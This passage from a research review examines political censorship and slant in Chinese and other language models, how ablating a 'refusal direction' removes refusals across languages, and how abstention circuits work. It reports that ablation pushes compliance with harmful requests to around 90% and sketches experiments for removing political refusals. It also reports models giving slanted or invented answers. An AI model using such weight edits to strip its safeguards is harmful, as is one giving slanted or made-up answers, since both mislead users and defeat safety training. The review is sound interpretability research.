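Removing refusals can also make slanted answers more common without changing the model's leaning. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions, gives the official account for 30, and gives a factual account for 10. If ablation stops the refusals and the other two responses keep their proportions, the model will give 75 slanted answers and 25 factual ones. The number of slanted answers more than doubles, but their share of all answers is still three quarters. A before-and-after comparison of slant therefore needs to exclude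 refusals.

### Refusal and slant across Qwen generations

Frank compared three generations of Qwen models on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure government messaging), leaving out refusals.

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
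| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Frank concludes that slant has replaced refusal as the main form of control in this model family, but calls the trend suggestive because it covers only one developer. The refusal rate rose before it fell, and the counts are so small that two models with the same underlying refusal rate would differ by four refusals to none about one time in ten.

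The rise in slant is also small. Qwen3-8B's average corresponds to 58 of 60 points on 12 answers, which left almost no room for a higher score. The scores are better evidence that every generation was heavily slanted than that slant grew. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* reports a slanted answer from an earlier model, Qwen2, which responded to a question about the Uyghurs in Xinjiang by stating that the Chinese government had always been clear about the issue.

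Yang and colleagues provide a larger test, with 2,412 responses from each of four Qwen models that accept images.

| Model | Refused | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

They describe this as a migration from refusal to slant, but refusals fell by only 4.4 points from the first model to the last, while slant rose by 28.2. Most of the additional slanted answers must therefore have replaced ordinary answers. The models also differ in size and architecture, so changes in how Alibaba trains them to handle politics may not explain the entire rise in slant.

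### How well automated judges recognize slant

Both trends depend on labels from language models acting as judges, and the two studies found opposite kinds of error in those labels. In this table, precision is the share of a judge's labels that human raters agreed with, and recall is the share of the human raters' labels that the judge also gave.

| Judge | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
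| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Frank) | Evasive | 33% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Yang and colleagues) | Slanted | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 (Yang and colleagues) | Slanted | 95% | 46% |

The 33% for Gemini means that the human rater agreed with 14 of its 43 "evasive" labels, as mentioned earlier. The human rater called only about 15 answers evasive in total, so Gemini found nearly all of them but also labeled many others evasive. Frank's judges agreed much more on some subjects than others. They were close to consensus on Tiananmen but split two or three ways on questions about Uyghurs.

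The high slant scores on Chinese politics are probably roughly right, even if differences of half a point mean little. A judge that overcounts evasion may also overstate slant, but Gemini gave the Qwen models scores near 1 on matched questions about other countries, and human raters also found that nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers were slanted.

Yang and colleagues' judges missed more than half of the slanted answers that people found. If the precision and recall of Claude Opus held for all nine models in the study, the overall rate of slant would be about

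0.86 × 10.9% / 0.44 ≈ 21%

instead of the measured 10.9%. This is only a rough correction, because the human raters often disagreed with each other about slant.

The trend across generations is distorted if the judge misses more slanted answers in some generations than in others. Open endorsement rose from 47% of slanted answers in the oldest Qwen model to 75% in the newest, and it is probably easier to notice than a quiet substitution. The typical answer also grew from about 200 to 800 characters, which gives a judge more text to find slant in. Both changes could exaggerate the measured rise in slant, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the rate rose almost sevenfold.

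### State media in pretraining text

The best evidence for slant from pretraining comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched for long stretches of the same wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of CulturaX's Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.

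The share of documents that matched the state's wording was higher for political subjects, ranging from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Only 12% of all the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep the other 88%.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that commercial models had memorized text from Chinese state media. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed other common Chinese phrases. This suggests that the models' training data included state media text, but not that this text changed their answers.

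The researchers also tested whether such text can change a model's answers. They continued the pretraining of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on news scripted by the state, a second on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on general Chinese web text. All versions then received the same ordinary training in following English instructions.

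After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democracy, while the original model and the version trained on general web text called it an autocracy.

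These models had no post-training on approved answers or political refusals, so slant can arise without either. The 80% figure measures only how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much. The state media came last in training, which probably gave it more influence than if it had been mixed into the original pretraining data. Ablating the refusal direction in these models would cleanly test whether slant from pretraining remains, but Waight and colleagues did not study ablation.

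They also looked for the same pattern outside China, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. They asked four commercial models about each country in English and in its own language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models answered more favorably in its own language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways that could affect what people write.

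The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 gave the answer more favorable to China for 99% of the prompts. Post-training on approved answers could explain a gap this large, but so could a larger share of Chinese text in R1's pretraining data.

A model can also acquire bias by training on the text that remains after censorship, which Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt call "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025). They asked seven American models about sensitive subjects in Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They then trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier also correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of news articles from Chinese state media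 and the *New York Times*.

The classifier labeled answers to Simplified prompts as resembling censored text significantly more often than answers to Traditional prompts for GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. Llama's answers also differed significantly on everyday nouns, so its result may reflect general differences between the scripts. For the two Claude models, the classifier labeled many answers to Traditional prompts as resembling censored text, but almost no answers to Simplified ones.

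Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, but the classifier gives clear support for only three. They also count differences in sentiment, word associations and refusals as evidence. They count a difference in refusals in either direction, and most of the models refused more in Traditional characters. They acknowledge that cultural differences, or the amount of training text in each script, could cause some of the differences they found.

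### Political slant before and after ablation

Few studies have measured political slant in the same model before and after removing its refusal direction. Casademunt and colleagues measured false claims, which overlap with slant but are not the same. Ko made a more direct comparison, using pairs of opposing statements. In most pairs, one statement fits the position of Taiwan's government and the other fits Beijing's. For the 1989 crackdown, one fits the documented record. Ko asked the models whether each statement was true and calculated

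score = P(yes to the first statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement)

A model that always sides with Beijing scores −1, one that always takes the other side scores +1, and one that does not distinguish between them scores 0. These are the average scores for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in Traditional Chinese.

| Subject | Original | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status (16 pairs) | −0.07 | +0.20 |
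| The 1989 crackdown (3 pairs) | +0.09 | +0.52 |
| Other countries (3 pairs) | +0.94 | +0.97 |

The edit moved the model away from Beijing's position, especially on the events of 1989, but did not remove that position. The model's probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China fell from 0.92 to 0.77, and in English from 0.90 to 0.80.

Open questions gave a similar result. The original model called something "an inalienable part of China", or used a close variant, in 166 of 243 answers, and the edited model did so in 115. The edited model used the phrase at the start of 85 answers, down from 160, and later in the text in 30, up from 6. This may be because the edit weakened a stock opening from post-training more than it weakened the underlying claim.

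The models nearly always answered yes or no in this test, so refusals can't explain the change in scores. Removing the direction may have weakened approved answers along with refusals. But both versions were heavily compressed, and the edited one stored many of its altered weights at a higher precision, which could have improved its accuracy by itself. The scores for other countries can't rule this out, because they were already too high to show a general improvement.

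The remaining slant could come from pretraining or from approved answers that do not depend on the refusal direction. Pretraining is a plausible source of some of it. Ko searched 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that text about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as text in Traditional characters. Testing the base model for the same slant would help separate the two sources.

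### Whether ablation reveals an "uncensored view"

Ko notes that edited models are popular partly because people assume that a model that no longer refuses is free of political censorship. They reason that pretraining gave the model its real view, post-training hid it, and ablation uncovers it. This reasoning is sound for some facts, since a model can withhold information that it clearly has, but it is much weaker for opinions.

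Ablation can change how readily a model agrees with statements, regardless of their content. In the American model Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, removing the refusal direction raised the probability of answering yes to "Is Taiwan a country?" in Traditional Chinese from 0.22 to 0.51. It also raised the probability of answering yes when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, from 0.42 to 0.60. The first increase alone therefore does not show that the edit uncovered support for Taiwan's statehood. Across all the pairs of opposing questions on Taiwan and 1989, the edit changed Bolt's average score by at most 0.06.

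The edited Qwen model's position on Taiwan also depended heavily on wording. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the probability that the model called Taiwan part of the People's Republic fell from 0.77 to 0.33. Four sentences of standing instructions that stated Taiwan's position raised the model's average score on Taiwan's status from +0.20 to +0.97. Ko suspects that instructions stating the opposite would work as well, but did not test this. The answer varies so much with the prompt that it makes little sense to treat any one answer as the model's hidden view.

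*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested models on decisions that gave them nothing to censor. The original models refused none of 10,800 decisions, but removing the refusal direction still changed the results. Optimism shifted in the same direction in both model families tested, and both expressed uncertainty less often. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. The study concludes that these changes are collateral damage, because there was no refusal hiding an underlying view.

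That conclusion may go slightly too far. Cautious wording can also be a trained behavior, so if a model expresses less uncertainty after the edit, the edit may have removed a restraint. The opposite shifts in confidence are harder to explain this way. At the least, a change in a model's political answers is evidence of a suppressed opinion only if its nonpolitical answers don't change similarly.

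Even an edit that removed every effect of post-training would not reveal a neutral view, because the model would keep whatever it learned from pretraining text. Waight and colleagues' experiment shows that state media in that text can itself produce slant.

### Measuring slant without a neutral baseline

One objection to all these measurements is that there is no neutral position from which to measure slant. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, uses the constitution of the Republic of China as the reference for facts about Taiwan, but other people would choose a different one. Ko also points out that some of the test's wording takes a side in Taiwan's own politics, for example by calling the People's Republic "China".

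A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a model is balanced. The original Qwen model scored almost exactly zero on whether the Chinese army fired on civilians in 1989, even though the event is documented.

The best reply to the objection is that many claims can be checked even when people disagree about what a balanced answer would be. People who disagree about Taiwan's future can still agree that Beijing does not govern the island today. When Ko asked in English whether Taiwan was under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic, the edited Qwen model's probability of answering yes was 0.70, compared with 1.00 for the original. Slanted answers also often contain checkable errors. Among the answers that failed Yang and colleagues' fact check, 57% of the slanted ones invented or relabeled facts, compared with 13% of the others.

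Fact-checking does not catch slant that comes from omission. An answer about Xinjiang could describe only roads, schools and economic growth, and every sentence could be true. Checking the answer against a list of facts it should include would catch the omission, but people can dispute which facts belong on the list.

Comparisons avoid part of this difficulty because they do not require defining a neutral score. Frank's matched questions show that a model treats Chinese subjects differently from similar subjects elsewhere, but not which treatment is right. Ko's comparison similarly does not depend on knowing the correct score for Taiwan's status. Removing the refusal direction moved Qwen's average score by 0.27 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the model still usually agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

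## Language dependence of censorship and of its removal

Many of the ablation experiments used English prompts, while many measurements of slant used Chinese ones. Combining their results requires knowing whether a model censors more in one language, whether the same direction controls refusal in both, and whether an edit based on English prompts also works in Chinese. Researchers have often compared models' behavior in the two languages, but the main evidence about shared directions concerns refusal of harmful requests rather than political censorship.

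### Refusals in English and Chinese

Frank asked eight models sensitive questions in English and Chinese. The English set had 32 questions at four levels of provocation, and the Chinese set had 16, all at the two most provocative levels. Slant scores run from 1 (neutral) to 5 and exclude refusals.

| Model | Developer | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese | Slant in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
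| GLM-Z1-9B | Zhipu | 0% | 18.8% | 3.75 |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 0% | 18.8% | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 0% | 18.8% | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | DeepSeek | 0% | 12.5% | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 12.5% | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.33 |

The other two models, both from the Qwen3.5 generation, refused nothing in either language and gave slanted answers in both.

The harsher Chinese set could explain the whole difference for Qwen3-8B. The model refused four questions in each language, and if the four English ones were all at the two harshest levels, its refusal rates at those levels would be the same in both languages. Tone can't explain the results for the first four models, because they answered even the harshest English questions. Each refused only two or three Chinese questions, which could be chance for a single model, but together they refused 11 in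 Chinese and none in English. Another table in the same paper gives four refusals each for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4-mini instead of three.

GLM-Z1 shows the clearest language dependence. It gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Missing knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the refusals.

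A language gap does not prove that a developer trained a model to censor, because Microsoft's Phi-4-mini shows the same rise as GLM-Z1. Censored Chinese text in the pretraining data or weaker general training in Chinese could also contribute. But Frank's human raters labeled none of Phi-4-mini's Chinese answers as refusals and 59% as evasive, so the model may have been deflecting.

The same raters found official framing in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers and in none of GLM-4's, so neither a Chinese developer nor a Chinese prompt is enough to produce slant. The 32 answers per model apparently come from only 16 questions, each answered once normally and once with an unrelated direction ablated. If so, the 94% represents 15 of 16 questions.

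Later training can also widen the gap between languages. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) analyzes a test by the nonprofit SpeechMap, which put 50 questions about China to several models. In Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 fully answered 52% of the questions, the original R1 30%, and the updated R1-0528 2%. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the original R1. DeepSeek built both versions of R1 from V3, so its further training seems to have tightened the restrictions mainly in Chinese. Some positions appeared in both languages, such as China's claim to the Indian-administered territory of Arunachal Pradesh.

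CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar gap in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. On average, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

One exception is Lin's *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, which reports over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English. Lin chose the questions because the model had refused them in English, which exaggerates the difference. The Chinese answers were also no less censored. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the model always refused in English, but in Chinese it called the camps a lie.

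*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin from more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots. The chatbots were hosted services, so filters around the models may have made the results more similar across languages. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* reports that Qwen followed official priorities more closely in English than in Chinese or Danish when answering a single question.

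### The effects of language and developer

Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but the differences between Chinese and American models were larger than the differences between languages. They argue that the language of the training text therefore cannot fully explain the refusals. Their argument depends on censored Chinese text mainly affecting answers in Chinese. If it also affects answers in English, comparing languages would underestimate its influence.

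Language seems to matter more for the stance of an answer. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) chose 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country. They combined them with everyday writing tasks, such as a letter or the plot of a novel, to make 36,000 prompts per model, half in each language. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each response on a five-point scale from entirely favorable to entirely critical, or as a refusal.

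The mix of labels changed slightly more with language than with the model's country of origin. On a measure that is zero when two mixes are identical, the average was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for origin, and the gap between these averages was statistically significant. Language mattered most on issues about China, for which the results follow.

| Model | Entirely favorable, English | Entirely favorable, Chinese | Refused, English | Refused, Chinese |
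|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

All four models wrote more favorably in Chinese, but only the two Chinese models refused noticeably more often. This fits Pan and Xu's result if refusal depends mostly on the developer's training and slant depends more on the text available in each language.

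However, not all of the favorable texts are propaganda. A text was labeled favorable if it supported the issue named in the prompt, and one of these issues was the NBA's stance on pro-democracy protesters in Hong Kong. GPT-4o-mini also wrote more favorably about American issues in Chinese (18.5% against 10.2%), so part of the shift is a general tendency to be more positive in Chinese.

### One direction for harm refusal in many languages

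The main evidence that a refusal direction works across languages comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated Arditi and colleagues' harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages, including Chinese, and called the collection PolyRefuse. They therefore studied refusal of harmful requests and did not directly test political refusal.

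For each source language, the researchers discarded harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, then used Arditi and colleagues' method to find and ablate a refusal direction. They tested the model on 572 harmful prompts in each language. A classifier judged the answers after they were translated into English.

Ablating the direction found from English prompts sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ablating a direction found from Chinese, German or Thai prompts also raised compliance, to around 90% or more in every language where the models normally refused.

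Wang and colleagues explain this by showing that the refusal directions for different languages are nearly parallel. To see why that could happen, suppose that writing a prompt in Chinese adds the same vector z to every activation. A harmless Chinese prompt then has the activation m + z, and a harmful one has m + z + kr, where r is the refusal direction and k is the strength of the signal. Subtracting one from the other gives

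(m + z + kr) − (m + z) = kr

The language vector cancels, leaving the same direction as in English. Ablation removes the component along r for any k, so an edit found in one language works in the other.

The strength k can still differ between languages, which would explain why models with a common refusal direction refuse less reliably in some of them. Before any ablation, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and 11.9% in Chinese. Wang and colleagues scored how well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts, with values close to 1 indicating clean separation. The score was 0.50 for English and 0.23 for Chinese.

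This score is only a rough guide to refusal. It was 0.32 for Yoruba, higher than for Chinese, although the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba.

### When a direction does not transfer

Directions transfer poorly from languages in which the model rarely refuses. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian and two languages with much less available text, Bashkir and Tajik. The last column shows compliance with harmful English requests, which was 4.9% before any ablation.

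| Language used to find the direction | Compliance in that language before ablation | Compliance in English after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 93% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 33% |

The model already complied with most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so comparing harmful and harmless prompts in those languages captured little refusal. The direction found with English prompts did work on requests in both languages, which suggests that the problem is finding the direction, not applying it.

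Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages do not reliably affect refusal in any language. This is slightly too strong, because ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 72%.

### Whether political refusal would transfer too

It is reasonable to infer that political refusal also transfers between languages if a model refuses the same political questions in English and Chinese, as Qwen3-8B may do with questions about Tiananmen. If political and harm refusal also share a mechanism, a direction found from harmful English requests might stop political refusals in Chinese.

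The inference is much weaker for a model like GLM-Z1, which refuses political questions only in Chinese. For political refusal, English is to this model roughly what Bashkir is to Qwen2.5-14B for harm refusal. In the earlier simplified model, let t_P again stand for recognized political sensitivity and r for the decision to refuse. An English political question then has the activation t_P, because the model answers it, while the Chinese version has t_P + z + r. Contrasting English political questions with ordinary ones gives only t_P, and ablating that from the Chinese question leaves

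z + r

The edit leaves the refusal signal unchanged. It could still stop the refusal if it removed t_P before the model used t_P to compute r, but Wang and colleagues' result would not explain this, because it concerns languages in which the model already refuses.

Even a successful transfer might change little in a model like Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely refuses in Chinese.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used English text to find directions for liberal and conservative views, then steered models in several languages. In the languages other than English, the models became more likely to refuse or give irrelevant answers. These directions concern political opinion rather than censorship, but the results show that a political edit found in English can have different side effects in other languages.

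### Edited and retrained models in Chinese

The most direct evidence on Chinese answers after ablation is Ko's comparison of two versions of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The edit affected refusals and slant similarly in English and Chinese. If the developer found the direction using English prompts, it transferred successfully to Chinese, but one edited model is weak evidence about others.

After Lin's ablation stopped Qwen2-7B from refusing in English, the model's English answers tended to repeat what it had already been saying in Chinese. For example, it now called the camps in Xinjiang a lie in both languages. Its English refusals may have hidden the same official account it gave in Chinese.

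Other evidence concerns R1-1776, which Perplexity retrained instead of ablating. In the forum post *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, iliang reports asking the model in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country. Its lengthy reasoning included a plan to avoid words such as "president", and it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Another user disputed that this was censorship and quoted American diplomatic statements, but those statements only acknowledge China's position, whereas the model asserted it as fact. The post describes a single answer, so it does not establish how often the model responds this way.

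TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* describes a somewhat more systematic test. A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government. R1-1776 refused many of the requests in Chinese. Qwen2.5-72B complied with most of them in English but only about half in Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less likely to answer in Chinese.

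xlr8harder suspects that training to answer political questions generalizes poorly to Chinese because so much political text in that language is censored. This is plausible, but Claude had translated the requests and xlr8harder could not check the translations. TechCrunch also gives no refusal rate for R1-1776 and does not identify the version tested. Since Rager and colleagues found that compressing this model to 8 bits brought back its refusals, compression could explain some of the result.

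### The experiment that would decide it

A direct test would be to find directions from English prompts, ablate them, and ask the edited model political questions in Chinese. This would require one model that refuses political questions in both languages and another, such as GLM-Z1, that refuses them only in Chinese.

| Direction whose ablation stops political refusals in Chinese | What the result would suggest |
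|---|---|
| Found from political questions refused in English | Political refusal uses the same mechanism in both languages |
| Found from harmful requests refused in English | Political and harm refusal share a mechanism across languages |
| Found only from political questions refused in Chinese | Political refusal in Chinese is at least partly separate |

Researchers do not appear to have published this experiment. In the closest test, Frank asked political questions in Chinese while ablating unrelated directions. With and without the ablation, 29 of 64 answers were slanted, but Frank does not report the same test for the political direction. Frank also reports that ablating the political direction ended all refusals on sets of 48 prompts in four models. These sets may combine the 32 English and 16 Chinese questions, but the paper does not separate the results by language.

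The experiment would also need far more questions than Frank's 16. At GLM-Z1's refusal rate of 18.8%, researchers would have to screen about 270 Chinese questions to find 50 that the model refuses. People who read Chinese would then have to check the new answers for slant and factual errors.

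## Abstention, or declining to answer for lack of knowledge

Chat models also decline questions because they lack the knowledge to answer them. This behavior, called abstention, has a different cause from political refusal and harm refusal, and removing it usually makes the model guess.

### Similar wording, different causes

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* builds its prompts from templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" The model should reply that it has no information if the target is an invented person, and decline in order to protect privacy if the target is a real private person, but either reply could begin with the same apology.

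If ablation removes the abstention, any number the model gives for the invented person is false. Removing the refusal might lead the model to give the real person's number if it appeared in the training data. Most private people's numbers did not, so the model would probably invent one here too. A refusal on grounds of privacy or safety therefore does not show that the model has the information.

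Researchers often group missing knowledge with two problems that more knowledge would not solve. A question can be ambiguous, in which case the model should ask what the user means, or it can have no valid answer, as when it asks for a number divided by zero.

Stock phrases make abstention harder to study. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B began nearly all its abstentions with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". A probe trained to distinguish abstentions from wrong answers mainly detected that the model was about to write this opening. Another direction, found by difference in means, partly reflected the question's topic and how recent its subject was, so neither direction cleanly measures missing knowledge.

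### Early evidence that models represent what they do not know

A model that answers an unanswerable question may still represent it internally as unanswerable. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin et al., 2023) reported early evidence of this from the activations of overconfident models.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of whether a model recognizes the person or thing in a question. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some directions were active for athletes or movies the model could recall facts about, and others were active for those it could not.

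The autoencoders learned these directions from a base model, but they also affected whether the chat version refused. This suggests that pretraining produces the recognition signal and that post-training connects it to abstention. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, so adding an "unknown" direction could make a model abstain partly by interfering with its recall.

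### The default "can't answer" signal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how recognition leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to answer or abstain. They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's computation with features, each of which tends to represent a recognizable concept. They used it to trace which features activate or inhibit others, then tested their account by changing features in Haiku itself.

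When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about him with "pickleball". The abstention thus seems to belong to the assistant behavior that post-training adds. The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
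2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features specific to that person activate "known answer" and "known entity" features.
4. These inhibit the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model gives the answer that its other features favor.

The third step fails for Batkin. Other features still make naming a sport more likely, but the "can't answer" features have a stronger effect on the first word of the reply.

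| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" features | Haiku sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Haiku does not refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a little-known author | Strengthen "known answer" features | Haiku invents an answer instead of abstaining |
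| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher | Strongly weaken "known answer" features | Haiku abstains instead of naming a paper he did not write |

The Karpathy case shows how the mechanism can fail without any intervention. Haiku recognized his name, which weakly activated the "known answer" features, but it did not recall a paper he wrote and instead named a famous one in his field. Familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about that person.

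In the Batkin experiment, suppressing the "can't answer" signal made Haiku produce an answer of the right type, even though it had no fact to recall and so no basis for choosing that answer. Abstention is the default in this mechanism, so ablating the signal would remove the protection against made-up answers for every unfamiliar name.

The evidence comes from a few selected prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not have the predicted effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

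### Recognizing an impossible question and answering anyway

In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. These questions don't involve gaps in knowledge, but it is easy to verify that they have no answer. In 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, Du and Hu looked for a direction that separates impossible mathematics and programming questions from answerable ones. They first removed the 100 directions along which the answerable questions varied most, then took the difference in means between the two groups.

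The resulting direction separated new questions with an average score of 0.939, meaning that it correctly ranks a random pair of one impossible and one answerable question about 94% of the time. In six base models, the score on mathematics questions was about 0.98, so the signal does not depend on post-training.

Yet the models often answered the impossible questions, for example by giving 0 for a cotangent that is undefined. In the tests where Du and Hu examined the wording, the models almost never plainly refused. In Frank's terms, the models detect the problem, but training has not reliably routed that detection to a suitable response.

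Steering shows that the signal can affect the response. Du and Hu found that adding the direction made models treat answerable questions as invalid more often, while subtracting it made them answer impossible questions more often. In Mistral-7B, both effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of a random direction, in both mathematics and programming. In Qwen3-14B, steering worked on programming but failed on mathematics. Language models assigned most of the labels, and the first author checked only the uncertain cases.

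Du and Hu also gave four models questions about a passage that did not contain the answers. The models almost never abstained, so Du and Hu could not test whether subtracting the direction reduces abstention when facts are missing.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa tested missing knowledge more directly in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026). They paired questions that differed only in one name, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. They built similar pairs for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, then found a direction for each of the three categories from 64 pairs.

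Adding the missing-knowledge direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B increased abstention, and subtracting it reduced abstention. Random directions had no clear effect. Directions from the matched pairs worked better than directions from unrelated collections of questions. This is the reverse of the earlier result for harm refusal in a small Qwen3.5 model, where matched prompts yielded no working direction.

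### Why the measured overlap with harm refusal varies

In most measurements, the directions for abstention and harm refusal have low cosine similarity. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found an average of 0.049 and a maximum of 0.183 across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues report 0.190 between the most effective missing-knowledge and harm directions. Du and Hu's direction for impossible questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.087 with harm refusal when variation among answerable questions was excluded, and 0.240 when it was included.

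*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* reports much higher cosine similarities, from 0.70 to 0.79, at the layer where the directions were most similar. The choice of model cannot explain the gap, because for Gemma-2-9B it found 0.71, while Aaliyan found 0.123 at the layer that worked best for harm refusal. The layers may differ, but the prompts are the more likely explanation, because the cosine in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* stayed high after its peak.

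The prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* cover subjects such as private records, account takeovers and toxic substances. Each has a knowledge version about something invented and a safety version about something real. The researchers removed openly harmful wording from the knowledge versions, but a request for an invented person's private records could still trigger a safety refusal. The "knowledge" direction would then partly represent refusal of harmful requests.

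The study's probe results fit this explanation. Probes trained to recognize safety refusals also distinguished the knowledge prompts from their answerable controls, with 80% to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on the knowledge prompts were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. The researchers prefer another explanation, in which a model first commits to declining and represents the reason only in its last layers. In those layers, the knowledge direction favored words such as "presently", and the safety direction favored words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

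The researchers also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction. This adds no evidence, because they defined the common direction as the one halfway between the other two. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the component along the halfway direction is always

√((1 + c)/2)

With c = 0.75 this gives 0.94, and even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

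### Whether removing harm refusal weakens abstention

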